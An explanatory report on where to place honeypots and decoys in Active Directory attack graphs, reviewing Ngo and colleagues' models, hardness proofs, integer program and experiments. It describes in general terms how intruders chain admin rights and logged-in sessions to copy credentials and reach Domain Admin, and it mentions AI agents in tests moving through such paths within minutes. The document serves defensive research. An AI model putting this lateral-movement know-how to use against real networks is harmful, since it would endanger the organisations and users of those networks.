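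The 8 percent success rate in the Swedish test can't be used for the probabilities in the game because it includes machines the attackers barely tried. The game's probabilities are the chances that an exploit works once someone tries it. A better estimate would require logs of individual attempts, including the failures.

### Active Directory graphs

In an attack graph of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for accounts and permissions, the nodes are mostly users, computers and groups. Each edge lets whoever controls one node take control of the next. Common edges include:

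- **AdminTo:** an account has administrator rights on a computer.
- **MemberOf:** an account belongs to a group and gets the group's permissions.
- **HasSession:** a user is logged in to a computer.

The third kind is dangerous because logging in can leave a password, or a scrambled form of it, in the computer's memory. An intruder might control an account with administrator rights on a computer where a senior administrator is logged in. The intruder takes over the computer and copies the senior administrator's credentials from memory to control that account too. The usual goal is Domain Admin, an account with control over the whole network.

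In an Active Directory attack graph, an attacker needs only one edge for each move, so the graph has no AND nodes and every attack plan is a path. Tools such as BloodHound, which both attackers and defenders use, build the graph largely from the directory's own records. This avoids some of the guesswork of vulnerability scanning, but a graph of permissions and logins leaves out many software flaws.

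### Simple and competent attackers

Ngo, Guo and Nguyen study honeypot placement on these graphs in *Catch Me if You Can*, and Ngo develops the work further in a 2026 thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*. The defender places up to $b$ honeypots on nodes where the model allows them, and the attacker starts from one of $s$ entry nodes. There are two kinds of attacker:

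- A **simple attacker** can't recognise honeypots and picks one of the shortest paths to Domain Admin at random.
- A **competent attacker** sees every honeypot and succeeds if any path avoids them all.

Let $y_i$ be the number of shortest paths from entry node $i$, and $y_i^B$ the number that avoid the honeypots in placement $B$. A simple attacker starting at $i$ succeeds with probability $y_i^B/y_i$. For a competent attacker, $R_i^B$ is 1 if a safe path exists and 0 otherwise. If a fraction $\varphi$ of attackers are competent, the defender solves

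$$\min_{|B| \le b}\ \sum_{i=1}^{s}\left[\varphi R_i^B + (1-\varphi)\frac{y_i^B}{y_i}\right]$$

Dividing the sum by $s$ gives the average chance of success.

In this model, a honeypot catches every simple attacker who reaches its node, and a competent attacker can't use the node at all. This makes it much stronger than a honeypot in the game by Durkota and colleagues, where an attacker may pick the real machine instead of its copy. The model's honeypot is more like a perfect monitor on a real computer than a fake computer beside it. Such a monitor would also detect activity by legitimate users, but the model has no false alarms.

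### Why choosing the best nodes one at a time can fail

An example by Ngo and colleagues has three entry nodes. The first and second each have two shortest paths, and the third has three. Computer 1 is on one path from each entry node, computer 3 is on both paths from the first, and computer 4 is on both paths from the second.

A greedy program picks the most useful computer first. Computer 1 stops simple attackers with probability

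$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac49$$

while computers 3 and 4 each stop 1/3. After choosing computer 1, the program gains another 1/6 from computer 3 or 4, so attackers succeed with probability 7/18, or about 0.39. Choosing computers 3 and 4 together would have reduced this to 1/3. The difference is larger against competent attackers. The greedy pair cuts off only one of the three entry nodes, while the better pair cuts off two.

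Finding the best placement is NP-hard against simple attackers, even when no shortest path has more than seven steps. Against competent attackers, the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of honeypots, $b$. Roughly, this means that there is probably no algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of the graph's size multiplied by a factor that depends only on $b$. Even a few honeypots may therefore be hard to place well on a large graph.

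In the proof for competent attackers, each entry node has two routes, which go through different computers. The defender must put honeypots on both computers to cut off the entry node. If each pair of computers serves at most one entry node, $b$ honeypots can cut off at most $b(b-1)/2$ entry nodes. To reach this number, the defender must find $b$ computers in which every pair serves an entry node. This is the clique problem, a standard hard problem in computer science.

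### The integer program

Ngo and colleagues solve the problem with a mixed-integer program. Let $B_i$ be 1 if node $i$ has a honeypot and 0 otherwise. The program counts the safe shortest paths backwards from Domain Admin, which has a count of 1:

$$y_i^B = (1-B_i)\sum_{j \in n(i)} y_j^B$$

Here $n(i)$ is the set of nodes that come directly after $i$ on a shortest path. For competent attackers, every edge from $i$ to $j$ in the full graph adds the constraint

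$$R_i^B \ge R_j^B - B_i$$

If $j$ can reach Domain Admin safely, so can $i$, unless $i$ has a honeypot.

The first equation multiplies two unknowns, which a linear program can't do. Let $v_i$ be the sum on its right-hand side. The program replaces the equation with three linear constraints:

$$y_i^B \le v_i, \qquad y_i^B \le y_i(1-B_i), \qquad y_i^B \ge v_i - y_iB_i$$

With a honeypot at $i$, these force $y_i^B$ to be zero. Without one, they force it to equal $v_i$.

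### Results on large graphs

The table shows the average success rates against ten honeypots, with 50 entry nodes drawn at random. The defender plans for one kind of attacker at a time and can place honeypots only on computers. The last column gives the running time for the simple attacker.

| Nodes | Edges | Simple attacker succeeds | Competent attacker succeeds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
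| 1,624 | 6,955 | 13.5% | 67.0% | 0.12 |
| 3,123 | 15,767 | 14.4% | 60.6% | 0.16 |
| 5,997 | 18,795 | 23.3% | 35.4% | 0.15 |
| 12,001 | 45,780 | 27.9% | 53.0% | 0.10 |
| 13,834 | 94,878 | 54.7% | 98.4% | 1.27 |
| 137,315 | 1,490,766 | 60.2% | 100% | 15.3 |

(The text of the paper gives slightly smaller figures for the largest graph, 137,207 nodes and 1,410,679 edges.)

Fifteen seconds is fast for a graph with about 1.5 million edges. Ngo and colleagues explain that Active Directory graphs are tree-like, and the problem is easy on a true tree. But ten honeypots on this graph stop only about 40 percent of simple attackers and no competent ones.

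Against simple attackers, the integer program did no better than the greedy method on four of the six graphs, including the largest. It helped more against competent attackers. On the graph with 5,997 nodes, these attackers succeeded 35 percent of the time against the program's placement and 54 percent against the greedy one.

A defender who doesn't know whether to expect simple or competent attackers can plan for both. On the same graph, the best plan for simple attackers alone lets 68 percent of competent attackers through. Giving both kinds equal weight reduces this to 36 percent but raises the success rate of simple attackers from 23 to 30 percent.

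All six graphs are synthetic, including the largest, which a program generated to imitate a real university's network. The experiments kept only the three kinds of edge listed above and left out other permissions an intruder could use, such as the right to reset someone's password. Adding these edges could open new paths around the honeypots.

### Logins change the graph hour by hour

A login edge appears when someone logs in and disappears some time after they log out. Ngo's thesis reports that only 4,039 of the 1,151,962 edges in an October 2021 snapshot of a university's network were login edges. But a single administrator login can complete a new attack path.

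Ngo and colleagues take many snapshots of the network and look for one placement that works well on average. Solving all the snapshots together takes too long, so one method divides them into batches, finds the best placement for each batch, and picks the nodes that appear most often in those placements. Another method groups similar snapshots and solves a few typical ones together.

The first tests of these methods used random logins. Simple attackers succeeded 79.6 percent of the time against a placement based on one snapshot, compared with 72.9 percent against the best voting result. Voting took more than two and a half hours to compute. Solving 100 randomly chosen snapshots together took about three minutes and was almost as good, at 73.3 percent. Grouping the snapshots and choosing typical ones gave practically the same result as random choice but took six times as long.

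The high success rates come partly from unrealistic logins. Any of 72 users could be logged in to any of 500 computers, and each possible login was present half the time.

### Recorded logins from an organisation

Ngo and colleagues then used 102 days of login records from an anonymous organisation, from June to October 2022. The records cover 14,249 sessions by 270 users on 338 computers. They contain only 1,015 different pairs of user and computer, so most sessions repeated an earlier pair.

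Logins were more frequent during working hours, and some ordinary employees' sessions lasted about eight hours. Nearly 64 percent of the login edges had a pattern over time that closely matched at least one other edge's. New user-computer pairs kept appearing throughout the period.

The program computed the placement from roughly the first ten days of data, and the researchers tested it on the following 2,073 hours. With ten honeypots, the success rate averaged 5.8 percent across both kinds of attacker. It rose when more people were logged in and during a burst of new logins in the sixth week. Ngo and colleagues suggest recalculating the placement from time to time.

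The paper describes the result as close to optimal, with a gap of 0.049 for ten honeypots. If this gap is in the same units as the attack success rate, the best possible rate is about 0.058 − 0.049 = 0.009. The placement would then let through about six times as many attacks as the best one, although both rates are low.

The test uses real login times, but the researchers assigned the recorded users and computers at random to nodes in a synthetic graph. In a real company, people with powerful permissions may log in at different times and on different machines from everyone else, and random assignment removes that connection. The test is therefore good evidence that a placement can keep working through realistic changes over time, but weaker evidence about the success rate in any real company.

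### Placing decoys to gain time

A patient attacker can use a path that no single snapshot of the network contains. The attacker might use one login on Monday to reach a computer, then wait there until an administrator logs in on Wednesday. Ngo's thesis models this with a graph in which each edge has a list of times when it exists. An attack path must use its edges in chronological order, but the attacker can wait at any node.

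The defender now tries to get as much warning as possible. The response time $RT(\pi,C)$ is the time between the attacker's first contact with a decoy and the moment the attacker reaches Domain Admin, for path $\pi$ and decoy placement $C$. The defender solves

$$\max_{|C| \le b}\ \min_{\pi}\ RT(\pi,C)$$

If any path avoids all the decoys, the response time is zero. The response time is the worst-case warning time, because the attacker knows where the decoys are.

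Waiting helps this attacker. In an example from the thesis, each step takes one unit of time, and the last two steps after the decoy are possible only at times 6 and 7. An attacker who moves onto the decoy at time 2 sets off the alarm at time 3 and reaches Domain Admin at time 8, which gives the defender five units to respond. If the attacker waits until time 5, the alarm goes off at time 6 and the defender has only two units.

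This placement problem is NP-hard too. Ngo uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes and combines good placements. To save time, it tests most candidates on a small set of important attack paths and checks only the promising ones on the full graph. On synthetic graphs with recorded logins and up to 12,001 nodes, the best average response times ranged from 1.7 to 5.3 units.

The login data came in hourly snapshots, so a unit corresponds to about an hour. But much of this warning time comes from assuming that every step takes a full unit. If all the remaining edges are already open, an attack program could take several steps within minutes, as the AI agents in Tracebit's tests did.

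The defender also needs enough decoys to cover every path. Ngo gave the defender 1.5 times the minimum number and let the program place decoys on 90 percent of the nodes. In the earlier experiment on the largest graph, ten honeypots on computers didn't cut off any entry nodes, so a company of that size might need many more.

### Recorded data and field trials

The studies by Ngo and colleagues use progressively more realistic data, but their attackers always follow the model's rules. Ngo's thesis also includes an attack graph collected from a real organisation. Ngo uses it to test a program that helps administrators choose which permissions to remove, not where to place honeypots, and the administrators' decisions are simulated.

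Neither Ngo and colleagues nor Durkota and colleagues report a field trial, in which a company would install honeypots on a working network according to a computed placement and record what real intruders did. Their results therefore can't show how many intrusions a computed placement would catch or how many false alarms it would cause.

A trial comparing a computed honeypot placement with an administrator's in a single company would probably take too long. If the administrator's placement catches 30 percent of intruders and the computed one catches 50 percent, detecting the difference at a 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power would require about 90 independent intrusions for each placement. Intruders who succeed without touching a honeypot may also never appear in the records, which would make both placements look better than they are.

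Several companies could share their data. With hired attackers instead of real intruders, the researchers would at least know about every attack, including those the honeypots missed. The Swedish exercise shows that this kind of comparison is possible, although attacks by the same two teams would not be independent.
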